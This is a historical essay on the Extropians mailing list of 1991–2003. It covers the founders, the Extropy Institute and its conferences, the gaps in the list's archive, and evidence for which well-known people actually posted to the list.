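# Who took part in the Extropians mailing list and where they went next

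## What the Extropians list was and what counts as taking part

The Extropians list was an email discussion group for people who wanted technology to remove human limits, above all ageing and death. It began in 1991 and continued from 2003 under the name extropy-chat. The list was part of a small movement, strongest in California, that also had a magazine, a non-profit institute and a series of conferences. The movement's leading figure was the British-born philosopher Max More. The list attracts interest today mainly because a few of its participants went on to found organisations that study the dangers of artificial intelligence, and others went on to design forerunners of Bitcoin.

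### A mailing list in the 1990s

A mailing list is a shared email address that forwards each message, including replies to the list, to every subscriber. The Extropians list ran on Majordomo, a common program of the period. To join, a newcomer emailed it the words "subscribe extropians" followed by an address, as More explained in *Extropy Institute information* (1997). Subscribers received every post by email, either individually or bundled into a digest, with no front page or ranking.

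The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. The subjects include cancer vaccines, gun laws, quantum computing, the safety of tofu, a camp at the Burning Man festival and whether a participant called Eliezer should get a new name. Some senders began their subject lines with tags such as NANO, GUNS or HUMOR, so readers could skip topics that didn't interest them.

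### The magazine, the institute and the conferences

More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow and later became a law professor, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, before the mailing list began. Bell had coined the word that January as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. It stood for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Early definitions called extropy "a measure" of such things, but Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* later conceded that this wording may have misled readers and that extropy was only a metaphor. Entropy is also sometimes welcome, since life on Earth depends on the sun burning up its fuel.

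Extropian thinking was one version of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley had used that word decades earlier. He imagined "man remaining man" while realising new possibilities, in a passage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More went further in his definition, published in the magazine in 1990, and envisioned a "posthuman condition" in which people would have left many human constraints behind.

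Sources disagree on when the institute began. Natasha Vita-More, its last president, wrote in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) that More and Bell formed it in 1990. Bostrom gives 1992, and the institute's own FAQ gives 1988, the year of the first magazine. These dates may mark different steps, such as an informal start and a legal one, but this is a guess. The list's date is firmer, since More's 1997 information sheet and *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a history of the movement's factions, both give 1991.

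The conferences, which the organisers called Extro, started in 1994. The programmes in Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* cover all five:

| Conference | Dates | Place | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 30 April–1 May 1994 | Sunnyvale, California | Hans Moravec, roboticist |
| Extro 2 | 17–18 June 1995 | Santa Monica, California | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer |
| Extro 3 | 9–10 August 1997 | San Jose, California | Eric Drexler, nanotechnology theorist |
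| Extro 4 | 7–8 August 1999 | Berkeley, California | Max More |
| Extro 5 | 15–17 June 2001 | San Jose, California | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author |

The institute's page lists the first conference as starting on 20 April, which would make it twelve days long. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Russell Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY: Pre-Extro I conference party*, invited people to a potluck supper on Friday 29 April, the night before the conference opened.

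The magazine carried the long articles, the conferences brought people together in person every year or two, and they argued on the list the rest of the time. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important of the institute's activities, and recalled that many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He judged its best conversations to be in some respects far ahead of anything in print, but said the quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly". He was part of this milieu and co-founded a rival organisation, so he had reasons both to praise the list and to distance himself from it.

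In May 2006 the institute's board voted unanimously to close it, saying its mission was "essentially completed", but the mailing list continued.

### The Principles of Extropy

More wrote the movement's statement of values and kept revising it. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) listed five values. "Boundless Expansion" meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and eventually a move into space. "Self-Transformation" meant improving one's own mind and body, by experiment if necessary. "Dynamic Optimism" meant acting on positive expectations, and "Intelligent Technology" meant using tools to overcome biological limits. "Spontaneous Order" meant favoring arrangements that grow out of voluntary dealings, as prices do in a market, over central plans.

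The Extropians' libertarian leaning is clear. More regretted that the free market did "not yet exist in a pure form", and he listed democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism among the things people were evolving away from. The recommended reading includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's anarcho-capitalist *The Machinery of Freedom*, alongside Drexler on nanotechnology and Moravec on robots. Jim McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, described libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

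The optimism was just as strong, and it extended to artificial intelligence. More listed AI among the technologies that would speed up a change for the better. He wrote that "some of us" expected the singularity, a predicted period of change too fast to see beyond. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but within a few lines he recommended "surging ahead". By the fifth conference the institute openly acknowledged that AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology had dangers, even though it billed the event as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against technology's critics.

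The politics softened too, at least in the wording. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) listed seven principles, with "Open Society" replacing "Spontaneous Order". The new text opposed authoritarian control and favoured the rule of law, but dropped the earlier praise of the market. Bostrom took this as More stepping back from libertarianism. The change was fairly small, since the institute's FAQ still stated a general preference for markets and ruled out socialist extropians along with Stalinist, fascist and theocratic ones.

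Subscribers did not have to accept any of this to join the list. More posted the 1996 version there partly because he suspected that many newer subscribers had never read it, and he described it as a set of attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees". Bostrom remembered regulars who liked discussing the future but were not necessarily joiners. Being on the list is therefore poor evidence of a person's politics.

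### Subscribers, participants and associates

People call almost anyone with a connection to this movement a "member" of the list. Three narrower words are more useful:

- A **subscriber** received the list's mail.
- A **participant** wrote at least one message to the list that is still traceable.
- An **associate** wrote for the magazine, spoke at a conference or advised the institute, but has no traceable message on the list.

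The institute also had members, who in 1997 paid $30 a year in the United States and received a newsletter, *Exponent*, and discounts on conferences and back issues. Joining the list was separate, and the FAQ later stated that non-members were welcome on extropy-chat.

Subscribers are the largest group and the hardest to study, because reading leaves no record in an archive. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the main list and its regional offshoots drew thousands of subscribers over the years, and most people who considered themselves extropians never met another one in person. Many did not stay long. In an October 2001 message, *Re: META: List Focus*, one person complained that they had given up on the list because of the noise, and that friends who joined on their recommendation soon left for the same reason. This person still browsed the web archive and resubscribed briefly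 when a topic was good enough, such as whether we live in a simulation, so the subscriber roll would have included them for only part of the time they were reading.

Popular lists of names mix all of this together. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (Boyd Kane, 2026) quotes an online encyclopaedia's "notable members" of the mailing list, including Bostrom, Minsky, Kurzweil, Drexler, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney. A 2023 forum post, *a double feature on the extropians*, gives a similar list of "prominent members" of what it calls an online group, and also includes Minsky.

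Bostrom recalled Hanson and Finney as regulars at the conferences and on the mailing list. Minsky gave the keynote in 1995, sat on a panel in 1997 and served on the institute's council of advisers. Kurzweil gave the keynote in 2001 and was also an adviser. Neither speaking nor advising involves posting to the mailing list, so a person known only for those roles counts as an associate unless a message from them turns up.

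Who counts as a participant matters when someone claims that the list shaped later events. A participant who argued there every week for five years may well have changed his mind because of it, and the messages may show when. Minsky, by contrast, had been a leading AI researcher for decades before the list existed. The organisers invited him because he was already famous, so any influence probably ran mostly from him to them. Counting him as a member makes the list look like the source of ideas he already had.

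### Which messages survive

The public archive begins in July 1996. On 25 July, More told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and that posts now appeared in a web archive. When somebody asked about older messages, More (1996) replied in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there was no archive for the first five years.

The reason was that the list had been private until the move, and forwarding a post to an outsider required its author's permission, as Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list*. Publishing the old messages would have meant asking a very large number of people for permission, or taking the blame for not asking. Freeman considered anything of value from those years "essentially lost". He saw one real advantage in the old rule, that people could speak with some confidence that their employers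 would not hear of it. He also guessed that someone had once tried to sell the list's archives on AMIX, an early online market for information.

The list's early messages still existed in private hands in 1999. In June of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young participant, compared the missing years to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, reported having practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992", and believed that at least a couple of other people did too.

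The coverage is good from July 1996 on. McFadzean (2002), in *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, described a complete archive from that month, although Ziana Astralos (2002), in *Re: forum.javien.com*, warned that each of the three versions then online occasionally missed a few messages. Kane's copy of the old list holds about 130,000 messages. The dates are not always reliable. The index for August 2000 includes a message dated February 2036, presumably because of a badly set clock.

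Another break came in 2003, when technical trouble ended the old list and its users regrouped on a new system as extropy-chat. Adrian Tymes, who posted on both, commented under Kane's post that the new archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops. That looks too long, because an archive of the old list hosted by Wei Dai, another participant, contains a conference announcement dated 11 April 2003, James Hughes's *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA*. If extropy-chat started before the end of that year, the gap is under nine months.

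The first break is far more serious because it removes about five of the list's first twelve years, the ones in which the founding group held its discussions. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, credited Perry Metzger with starting the list and remembered him as "once an incredibly prolific poster". Anything Metzger posted before July 1996 is missing from the public archive. Someone who joined in 1991 and left in 1995 may not appear in it at all, and someone whose first archived message dates from August 1996 could have just joined or been a member for five years. The break doesn't affect the record of people who joined later. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* puts Dai on the cypherpunks list, a forum for activists who promoted cryptography, from 1994 to 1996 and on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, so his whole time there falls within the archive.

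A few early messages survive by accident. Whitaker sent his party invitation to the cypherpunks as well as the Extropians, and it survives in a cypherpunk archive at MIT. Such finds skew the early record towards people who were active in both groups, which makes the cryptographers look more prominent than they may have been. For everyone else before mid-1996, the evidence is conference programmes, back issues of the magazine and what people remembered later. A surviving message proves that its author took part, but a missing name in those years is very little evidence that someone didn't.

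### Later organisations by date

The organisations and projects connected to this circle, some closely and some distantly, are the Foresight Institute (1986), the World Transhumanist Association (1998), the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (2000), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005, closed in 2024), the blog Overcoming Bias (2006), the Bitcoin network and the website LessWrong (both 2009) and the AI company DeepMind (2010).

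## The founders, 1988 to 1994, and their later careers

### Two graduate students in Los Angeles

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, the son of a builder and a secretary. He told McClellan that as a child he read X-Men comics and sketched rocket boots, and that he couldn't seem to discuss his interests with anyone in 1970s Britain. He dabbled in the occult in his early teens, then moved on to science fiction, libertarianism and life extension. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford from 1984 to 1987.

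While still a student, he joined Alcor, an American organisation that practises cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to Live Forever Club's *Max More*, he became its 67th member in 1986 and founded its British branch the same year. So his interest in cryonics began before the Extropian movement and has outlasted the institute. McClellan found that many other Extropians had also come to the movement through cryonics.

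In 1987 he went to the University of Southern California on a fellowship for a doctorate in philosophy. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, he changed his surname to More to mark the fresh start, wanting "a constant reminder to keep moving forward". Tom Bell, a graduate student at the same university, liked More's ideas and began writing about them under the pen name T. O. Morrow.

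The first issue of their magazine came out in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed*, in an edition of 50 copies. The magazine soon had some distinguished readers, though probably not everyone Reason lists. The list includes the physicist Richard Feynman, who died in February 1988, months before the first issue. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle is much more plausible, since he later wrote for the magazine.

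Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reports that More and Bell listed libertarian politics as one of the magazine's topics in its first issue. In 1991 they gave the subject more space. Bell wrote about "privately produced law", David Friedman's idea that people would buy legal protection from competing firms rather than from a state monopoly, and More contributed an article called "Order Without Orderers".

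### Who founded the institute, and when

Of the three founding dates given for the Extropy Institute, 1990 has the best support. Vita-More, Reason's history, More's current biography and Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy* all give it, and Cordeiro was one of the institute's directors. These sources are not independent, because most of them probably rely on More or the institute's own records. But people who ran an organisation are more likely than outsiders to know when it started, and they had no obvious motive to pick 1990 when 1988 would have sounded better.

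Hughes agrees with Bostrom that the institute began in 1992. If that date is right, the institute could not have started the mailing list in 1991.

A smaller dispute concerns who the founders were. Reason calls FM-2030 the "third founding member". FM-2030 was a Belgian-born Iranian-American writer, originally named Fereidoun M. Esfandiary. He renamed himself after the year he would turn 100, by which he expected people to have conquered death. He had been writing since the 1970s about "transhumans", people in transition to something beyond the human.

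FM-2030 clearly influenced the founders, but it is doubtful that he was one himself. Vita-More names only More and Bell as founders. She had been close to FM-2030 since the early 1980s, when they put on futurist events together in Los Angeles, so she would have had every reason to credit him if he had been one. Cordeiro treats him as a forerunner, and Hughes describes him as a friend and supporter of More and the Californian group. He probably inspired the institute and lent it his name and encouragement. He died in 2000, and Alcor preserved his body.

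Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*, a short notice from 2006, lists Vita-More as the third founder instead. This looks like a confusion of the institute's last president with its first organisers, since she does not claim this in her own announcement.

### Perry Metzger starts the list

General histories tend to credit the mailing list to the institute, or to "the extropians" as a group. Cordeiro, for example, writes that the institute's email list "was launched in 1991" without saying who launched it. In May 2001, however, More began a message about Metzger with "Yes, Perry started the Extropians list" and referred readers to the 1991 entry in the institute's own history.

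More's statement is strong evidence, even though he wrote it ten years after the event. He was president of the institute at the time and was giving up credit he could easily have kept. The "yes" also suggests that he was confirming what someone else had just said. The two accounts are reasonably consistent if Metzger set up the list and the institute adopted it. More's 1997 circular says that the institute "sponsors" its forums, which is roughly accurate.

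It's much harder to find out when Metzger left. More recalled, without giving a date, that Metzger "eventually went cold turkey" and, as far as More could tell, "went on to make plenty of money". He said Metzger hadn't dropped by in a while, and joked about pulling him back in for the fifth conference, which was then five weeks away. So Metzger had stopped some time before the spring of 2001, probably well before.

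Other people kept the list running. Harry Hawk helped run it in its private years and reviewed books for the magazine, first as Harry Shapiro and an issue later as Harry Shapiro Hawk. David McFadzean, the administrator from 1996, probably also wrote *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), which describes running the list in 1996 and serving as a director of the institute from 2001 to 2004. The list had six moderators by the time it became extropy-chat.

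### Handshakes, parties and shared houses

The Extropians had a busy social life, which included the potluck supper that Russell Whitaker announced for the eve of the first conference. Reason describes an unofficial clubhouse called Nextropia and parties where some guests dressed as space colonists. The Extropians had a logo of five arrows spiralling outwards, and a handshake in which two people linked fingers and raised their hands until their arms were fully stretched. Several took new names in the spirit of More's. McClellan met a Jay Prime Positive and heard of a Mark Plus and a Simon! D. Levy.

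Romana Machado was one of the best-known figures in this scene. She worked at Apple, fixing bugs in the Newton, an early handheld computer, and earned extra money as a glamour model. She had written Stego, a free program that hides a message inside another file by changing the bits that matter least, so that an outsider sees nothing unusual. In 1995 she had just set up a shared house in Sunnyvale, the Exclave, with Dave Krieger and Geoff Dale. The three wanted to "increase each other's productivity", appeared regularly on a local radio talk show and were writing a book to be called *Frequently Questioned Answers*.

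Krieger also interviewed the computer scientist Mark Miller for the magazine. The answer about cryonics in the Extropy Institute's FAQ carries Krieger's name and opens with the remark that "being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you". The argument is that someone who signs up and is never revived is no more dead than they would have been anyway, so they can lose only the money.

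Natasha Vita-More was an artist who then still went by Nancie Clark. She had moved to Los Angeles to work in film and had interviewed futurists there, including FM-2030, years before More arrived in California. She and More married in 1996.

### What the reporters saw

In October 1994 *Wired* published "Meet the Extropians" by Ed Regis, a journalist who had attended the first conference that spring. More told Regis about his own childhood dreams of X-ray vision, disintegrator guns and walking through walls, a passage that Reason retells. Hughes credits the article with greatly raising the group's profile. Giulio Prisco writes in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that he joined the list after reading the article and had been an avid member ever since.

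McClellan's portrait came out in the *Observer* on 26 March 1995. Its subtitle calls the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult", and most of the piece is similarly amused. He spent a Sunday in Tim Freeman's apartment in Culver City, where members were discussing what to do about their finances. Plans for an Extropian cable news programme, which would report only advances in knowledge, reminded him of Soviet bulletins about tractor production. Jay tried to demonstrate a new version of the handshake, but the ceiling was too low for the leap to the stars at the end.

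He did not think they were stupid, though. He found More so calm and reasonable in argument that he felt himself "being drawn in", and he pointed out that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. He also asked More awkward questions. More denied that the Extropians were elitists and said that the benefits would reach everyone in the long run. More also argued that people pollute the air and the oceans because nobody owns them and nobody makes the polluters pay.

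The article also gives rare figures from the years before the public archive. The institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 or so people were checking the mailing list. The whole operation ran from an upstairs room in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. Machado said that people on the list called her Mistress Romana "because of my rather dominant attitude in argument". Her remark is good evidence that she posted, though it isn't a surviving message.

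The article is misleading about the proportion of women on the list. Three of the five people McClellan interviewed were women, but more than 80% of the respondents to a poll of Extropians in early 2002, cited by Hughes, were men. Hughes also mentions women who had left the list because of its "hyper-masculine style of argumentation". The poll came seven years after the article, but it seems unlikely that the list was anywhere near balanced in 1995. More asked McClellan not to speak to Machado, complaining that she was more interested in self-promotion than in extropy, so he may have foreseen the problem with colourful interviewees. McClellan interviewed her anyway and gave her a large part of the article.

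### Why the institute closed

The board's stated reason for closing in 2006, that the mission was essentially complete, is hard to take at face value. Vita-More said the mission was to "bring great minds together to incubate ideas" about new technologies, life extension and the future, which has no obvious end point.

The institute had been winding down for years. The magazine moved from print to the web in 1997. The last conference took place in 2001. The FAQ promised a sixth, but Vita-More's closing summary mentions only five, along with a 2004 summit on conservative opposition to new technology. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) called the board's vote "a post-hoc official stamp". Its author had got into longevity campaigning through the institute's forums, and thought the real end had come a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute would not try to expand as the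 Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had done.

This writer, more generous than the board's critics might be, accepted that the original goals had been met in one sense. Radical life extension, once a topic for small groups, was now on the evening news, and campaigners were raising serious money for research. But the success of the ideas doesn't explain why an organisation with a popular cause would close just as the public was getting interested.

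Money is a more likely reason, though the evidence comes from years earlier. In 1995, More admitted to McClellan that the institute was just scraping by. At the 1997 basic American rate of $30, 360 members would have brought in less than $11,000 a year.

The leaders also preferred a new project, the Proactionary Principle. It was More's reply to the precautionary principle, under which governments hold back a new technology until somebody shows it is safe. More wanted decision-makers to count what people lose by blocking a technology as well as what they risk by allowing it. Vita-More's announcement put this idea "first and foremost" among the institute's legacies and promised a network to promote it.

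Libertarians were sorry to see the institute close. The writer of Reason's notice had never joined but drove a car with the number plate EXTROPY. A blogger in History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) mourned "one of the most intriguing and unique libertarian organizations", but put its declaration of "victory" in inverted commas. The list continued because it cost much less to run than the institute and had its own moderators.

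### Where the founders went

More finished his doctorate in 1995 with a dissertation on personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person after great changes. The question had practical importance for him because he expected doctors to thaw him out one day. In 2001 he was signing his emails as "Senior Content Architect" at the company ManyWorlds. He later returned to cryonics, his oldest cause, and was president of Alcor from 2011 to 2020, according to Munk Debates' *Max More*. In August 2014 he told the list that Alcor was preserving Hal Finney, one of the list's best-known participants, and that he looked forward to throwing a party for Finney's revival.

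He is now director of communications at Biostasis Technologies, and he prefers the word "biostasis" to "cryonics". Prisco reports in *A conversation with Max More* that More has finished a book on biostasis, is looking for a publisher, and is writing a series of essays called "True Transhumanism".

Vita-More stayed closest to organised transhumanism. In the 1990s she designed "Primo Posthuman", a concept for replacing the whole human body with an artificial one, and in 2001 she announced a coalition to defend new technologies against their opponents. After the institute closed, she became chair of Humanity+ (called the World Transhumanist Association until 2008). The move was slightly odd, because the association had started as a less libertarian alternative to the Extropians. But Humanity+ now traces its history back to the Extropy Institute, so the rivalry has evidently faded. *The Transhumanist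 Reader* (2013), which she edited with More, lists her as a professor at the University of Advancing Technology.

As a law professor, Bell kept working on whether law has to come from a state, a question he had raised in the magazine in 1991. He had also written an article there about Extropia, an imagined home for Extropians that included a city floating far above the Earth. His later book *Your Next Government?* is about special zones and private communities with their own rules, and he put together Ulex, an open-source set of laws that such places could adopt. A former administrator of the list, who wrote *The Future Is Extropian*, also worked on Ulex, long after the institute had gone.

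Metzger made his career in computer systems and security. Prisco's 2014 article quotes Metzger calling himself a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist", so he still held the list's politics after leaving it. He also ran another mailing list, about cryptography, where Bitcoin's inventor announced the design in 2008.

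## Who posted: counts from the surviving messages, 1994 to 2003

### A quiet week in 1994

One set of figures survives from the private years of Metzger's list. James Wilson, a reader in Honolulu, forwarded these weekly statistics to the cypherpunks in June 1994. In his message, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson 1994), he joked to Tim May, a founder of the cypherpunks, that the Extropians list "sure has quieted down since your departure".

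The statistics show 24 messages from 21 posters, three of whom wrote twice and the rest once. The heading gives the period as 23 May to 3 June, which is twelve days, but the daily averages are correct only for a period of seven days.

Some of the people behind the addresses are easy to identify. Max More, writing from the University of Southern California, sent one message, which made up 18% of the week's text. Three people wrote twice. John K. Clark used an account at the WELL, an early Californian online service. Another used the name "nancc", which fits Nancie Clark, as Natasha Vita-More then called herself. The third appears only as "david". Among those who wrote once, "russw" was probably Russell Whitaker, and "sasha", at a computer science department in Boston, was probably Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who spoke at the third conference. Vincent Cate used his full name. One of the 21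 "posters" was the list's administrative address.

This week is too quiet a sample to conclude that the list had about twenty active people. It included the Memorial Day weekend and averaged three messages a day, compared with 30 to 50 in busier times. For much of 1993 the list was busier than the cypherpunks' own list, and its managers had tried ratings and quotas to keep the volume down. The week also can't show whether a handful of people usually wrote most of the messages, because there were so few and nobody wrote more than twice.

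### How many people there were

The public archive gives much better numbers. In *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, Boyd Kane counts about 2,000 authors for the old list's 130,000 messages, an average of 65 each. Kane says the messages span about eight years, though July 1996 to 2003 is closer to seven. Over seven years, that is about fifty messages a day, almost the same as in August 2000, so that month looks fairly typical.

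The figure of 2,000 is only a rough count of people. It could easily include someone twice if their email address changed with their job, and it leaves out people who only read the list.

Popular histories give a much smaller number. Jules Evans, quoted in Roughly Daily's *To be what you want to be*, writes that the list "only had about 100 people on it". That total is too low by a factor of about twenty for the years after 1996, even without the silent readers. It was already too low in 1995, when McClellan reported that about 500 people were checking the list. A hundred might be right for the first year or so, but Evans can't have meant that period, because he names Wei Dai, who joined in 1997. It could also be a fair guess at how many people posted regularly at any one time, in which case Evans mistook the regulars for the whole list.

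The number also depended on who was allowed to join. Harvey Newstrom, quoted by Yudkowsky in *Re: Nextropians*, remembered that the list had once been for paying members only. In December 1997 participants argued about whether to require institute membership again, which one of them said would cost $95 a year. In 1998 More announced a split in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, and by June the joining instructions in *Re: membership?* described a "members-only list". The archive for that year may therefore cover a narrower group than usual.

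Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Re: New option*, thought the membership fee missed the point. He wrote that running a mailing list cost almost nothing and that he could set one up that night, but nobody would care. He said people wanted the time and attention of a few participants, including Max, Natasha, Anders and Carl, and would follow them if they moved to another list.

### Who did most of the writing

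Crocker may have been right about whom people wanted to read, but they were not the people who wrote the most. The 100 consecutive messages numbered 1200 to 1299 in *extropians by date* (1999), from the autumn of that year, give an idea of how the writing was divided. At the pace of August 2000, this would be about two days of traffic. Treating each name or address as one person gives 29 senders:

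| Sender | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Spudboy100 (an AOL account) | 15 |
| Robert J. Bradbury | 13 |
| Technotranscendence | 9 |
| Spike Jones | 8 |
| Replicant00 (an AOL account) | 8 |
| Clint O'Dell | 7 |
| Phil Osborn | 6 |
| John Clark, Robert Owen | 4 each |
| Hal Finney, Amara Graps | 3 each |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Skye Howard | 2 each |
| 16 others | 1 each |

The top five senders wrote 53 of the 100 messages, and more than half of all senders wrote only once. Of the four people Crocker named, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg wrote one message each, and Max and Carl wrote none.

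The ranking of the most frequent posters would be different in another week. At least a third of the messages, including all but one of Spudboy100's, belonged to a quarrel about religion and its offshoots. The sample also covers only two days, so a regular could be missing because of a business trip. A larger sample would probably still show a few very busy writers and many occasional ones, as in most discussion groups.

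Thirteen of the hundred messages in the sample were about AI. Nine of them were in a thread Bradbury started called "Preventing AI Breakout", in which seven people posted, including Finney, Clark and the Australian novelist Damien Broderick. Both of Yudkowsky's messages in the sample were in that thread. The other four AI messages discussed what an AI might want and whether it would rewire itself. Thirteen is a lot for 1999, when few people outside research worried about such things, but a subscriber who read everything would have spent far more time on religion.

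Participants complained about this imbalance. In April 2001, Brian Atkins worried in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* that press coverage of the fifth conference would bring visitors to a list that was "a complete mess". Atkins was a director of the Singularity Institute, the AI organisation Yudkowsky had helped found the year before. The list was about to get a voluntary system for rating posters' reputations, but Atkins doubted it would help, because the worst offenders would ignore a bad rating or be proud of it. Six months later, another participant proposed in *Re: META: List Focus* moving the chatter to a separate social list, and predicted that Spike Jones would write half of it.

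### Regulars who did not become famous in AI

Most of the people who kept the list going do not appear in histories of AI safety.

**John K. Clark** has the longest traceable posting history in these samples. He was one of the three people who posted twice in the quiet week of 1994, he was arguing about religion and AI in 1999, and he was still starting discussions on his own mailing list in January 2026.

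**Spike Jones** joked often on the list, but he took its archive seriously. In December 1999 he wrote that people in the distant future might search it for "the first mention of some really terrific ideas". Yudkowsky's reply, *Our place in history* (1999), parodied the scholarship such searches would produce, starting with the 73rd Spike Jones study group of the 623rd century.

**Robert J. Bradbury** worked on ageing and spoke about it at the third and fourth conferences. Outside the movement he is known mainly for the "Matrioshka brain", his idea for a computer built as shells around a star, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He died in 2011.

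**Lee Daniel Crocker** was a programmer who rewrote the software behind Wikipedia in 2002. That work has probably affected more people's daily lives than anything else a regular did after the list. He also gave his name to "Crocker's Laws", which posters discussed in the 1999 sample. Someone who declares that they follow these rules permits others to be as blunt as they like, so that nobody wastes time being tactful. At the fifth conference he argued for less privacy, while other speakers argued for more.

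**Damien Broderick** was already an established writer. Extropy Institute's FAQ credits his 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala* with an early use of "transhuman". In Turing Church, Prisco calls *The Spike* (2001) one of the first and still one of the best books on the singularity. Gwern's *'transhumanism' directory* lists a 2025 obituary notice for him.

**Mike Linksvayer** went to work for Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences, and was representing it at a conference in Austin by March 2004. His blog, Gondwanaland (2004), also includes a long message he sent to the list in April 2000, a good example of the list's better posts. In it he reported on each speaker at a public symposium he had attended on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. He found the opening talks by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec boring but their answers to questions the most insightful of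 the day. He thought Ralph Merkle was right about nanotechnology but "extremely annoying".

Linksvayer recalled that Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up dangerous technologies, put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. Linksvayer disliked the scaremongering and suspected Joy of seeking fame, but he thought many of the concerns were valid. He remarked that neither the other speakers nor the list had given him the impression that extinction was impossible. So at least one regular took the risk seriously months before the Singularity Institute existed, although the movement officially preferred optimism.

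The same blog backs up More's memory of Metzger, whose output on mailing lists Linksvayer placed in "legendary times".

### Checking the famous names

Popular lists of "members" mistakenly include Kurzweil and Moravec, whom Linksvayer had to go to a lecture hall to hear. In September 2000, Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* already named Moravec, Minsky, Drexler and Kurzweil as people behind the movement. That was reasonable as a comment on their influence, but later writers have taken it to mean that they were on the mailing list.

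For years, the archive was also hard to search because the old website blocked search engines, so none of the messages appeared in Google. Wei Dai explained this in a comment under Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, and posted a copy that Google could index. Before that, anyone compiling a list of members would have found it much easier to rely on reputation than on messages.

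The table covers every name in the encyclopaedia's list that Kane quotes, plus Moravec, whom Evans adds. The conference roles come from Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, and the article counts come from Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine.

| Claimed member | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Julian Assange | Message of 5 February 2000 | Participant |
| Nick Bostrom | A 1996 message that he acknowledged in 2023; panel at Extro 4 | Participant |
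| Wei Dai | On the list from 1997 to 2003 | Participant |
| Hal Finney | Three messages in the 1999 sample; two magazine articles | Participant |
| Robin Hanson | Organised a debate on the list in September 1998; panel at Extro 3 | Participant |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Several messages in 1999; panel at Extro 5 | Participant |
| Nick Szabo | Four magazine articles; talks at Extro 5; Prisco remembers his contributions to the list | Participant, on Prisco's word |
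| Eric Drexler | Keynote at Extro 3 | Associate; posting unproven |
| Ray Kurzweil | Keynote at Extro 5; keynote at the 2004 online summit | Associate; posting unproven |
| Marvin Minsky | Keynote at Extro 2; panel at Extro 3; keynote at the 2004 online summit | Associate; posting unproven |
| Hans Moravec | Keynote at Extro 1; two magazine articles | Associate; posting unproven |
| Todd Huffman | Not in the Extro programmes | Unproven |

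Minsky argued with Extropians in person in 1997, when he sat on a panel with Hanson and Merkle about whether AI would arrive gradually or all at once. Drexler's talk that year was titled "How to be Cautious and Conservative", which probably seemed a little odd at a conference that celebrated boundless expansion.

The lack of messages is weaker evidence about Moravec and Minsky than about Drexler and Kurzweil. Moravec and Minsky gave their keynotes in 1994 and 1995, when they would have had most reason to join the list, and the public archive has nothing from those years. Drexler and Kurzweil gave theirs in 1997 and 2001, so anything they posted around then should still be there. A single genuine message would move any of the four into the first group, but would not be enough to count them as regulars.

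Assange's case shows that someone could count as a participant with little involvement in the list. Assange (2000) asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version without "the paranoid schitzophrenics, area 51 debutantes" and instructions for modifying one's sex organs. He also pasted in a story about an armoured car that the US Air Force had parked on a missile silo to stop an accidental launch. Two days later, Spike Jones (2000), in *Re: best-of-extropians?*, told him not to insult "our schitzophrenics". The message is consistent with Prisco's recollection that Assange mostly lurked and occasionally took part. He clearly read the list, but nothing in this message suggests that the list shaped WikiLeaks or that he thought highly of it.

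Both popular lists leave out Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the idea of the singularity famous, although he has a better claim to inclusion than Minsky or Kurzweil. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. He and the commentators joined an open discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Vinge also spoke at the fourth conference, but he was not a regular on the list.

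### Sex, country and occupation

Men wrote most of the messages. In the 1999 sample, only two of the 29 senders were clearly women, Graps and Vita-More, and they wrote four messages between them. Several others used nicknames or had first names that could belong to either sex, so the number of women may be higher.

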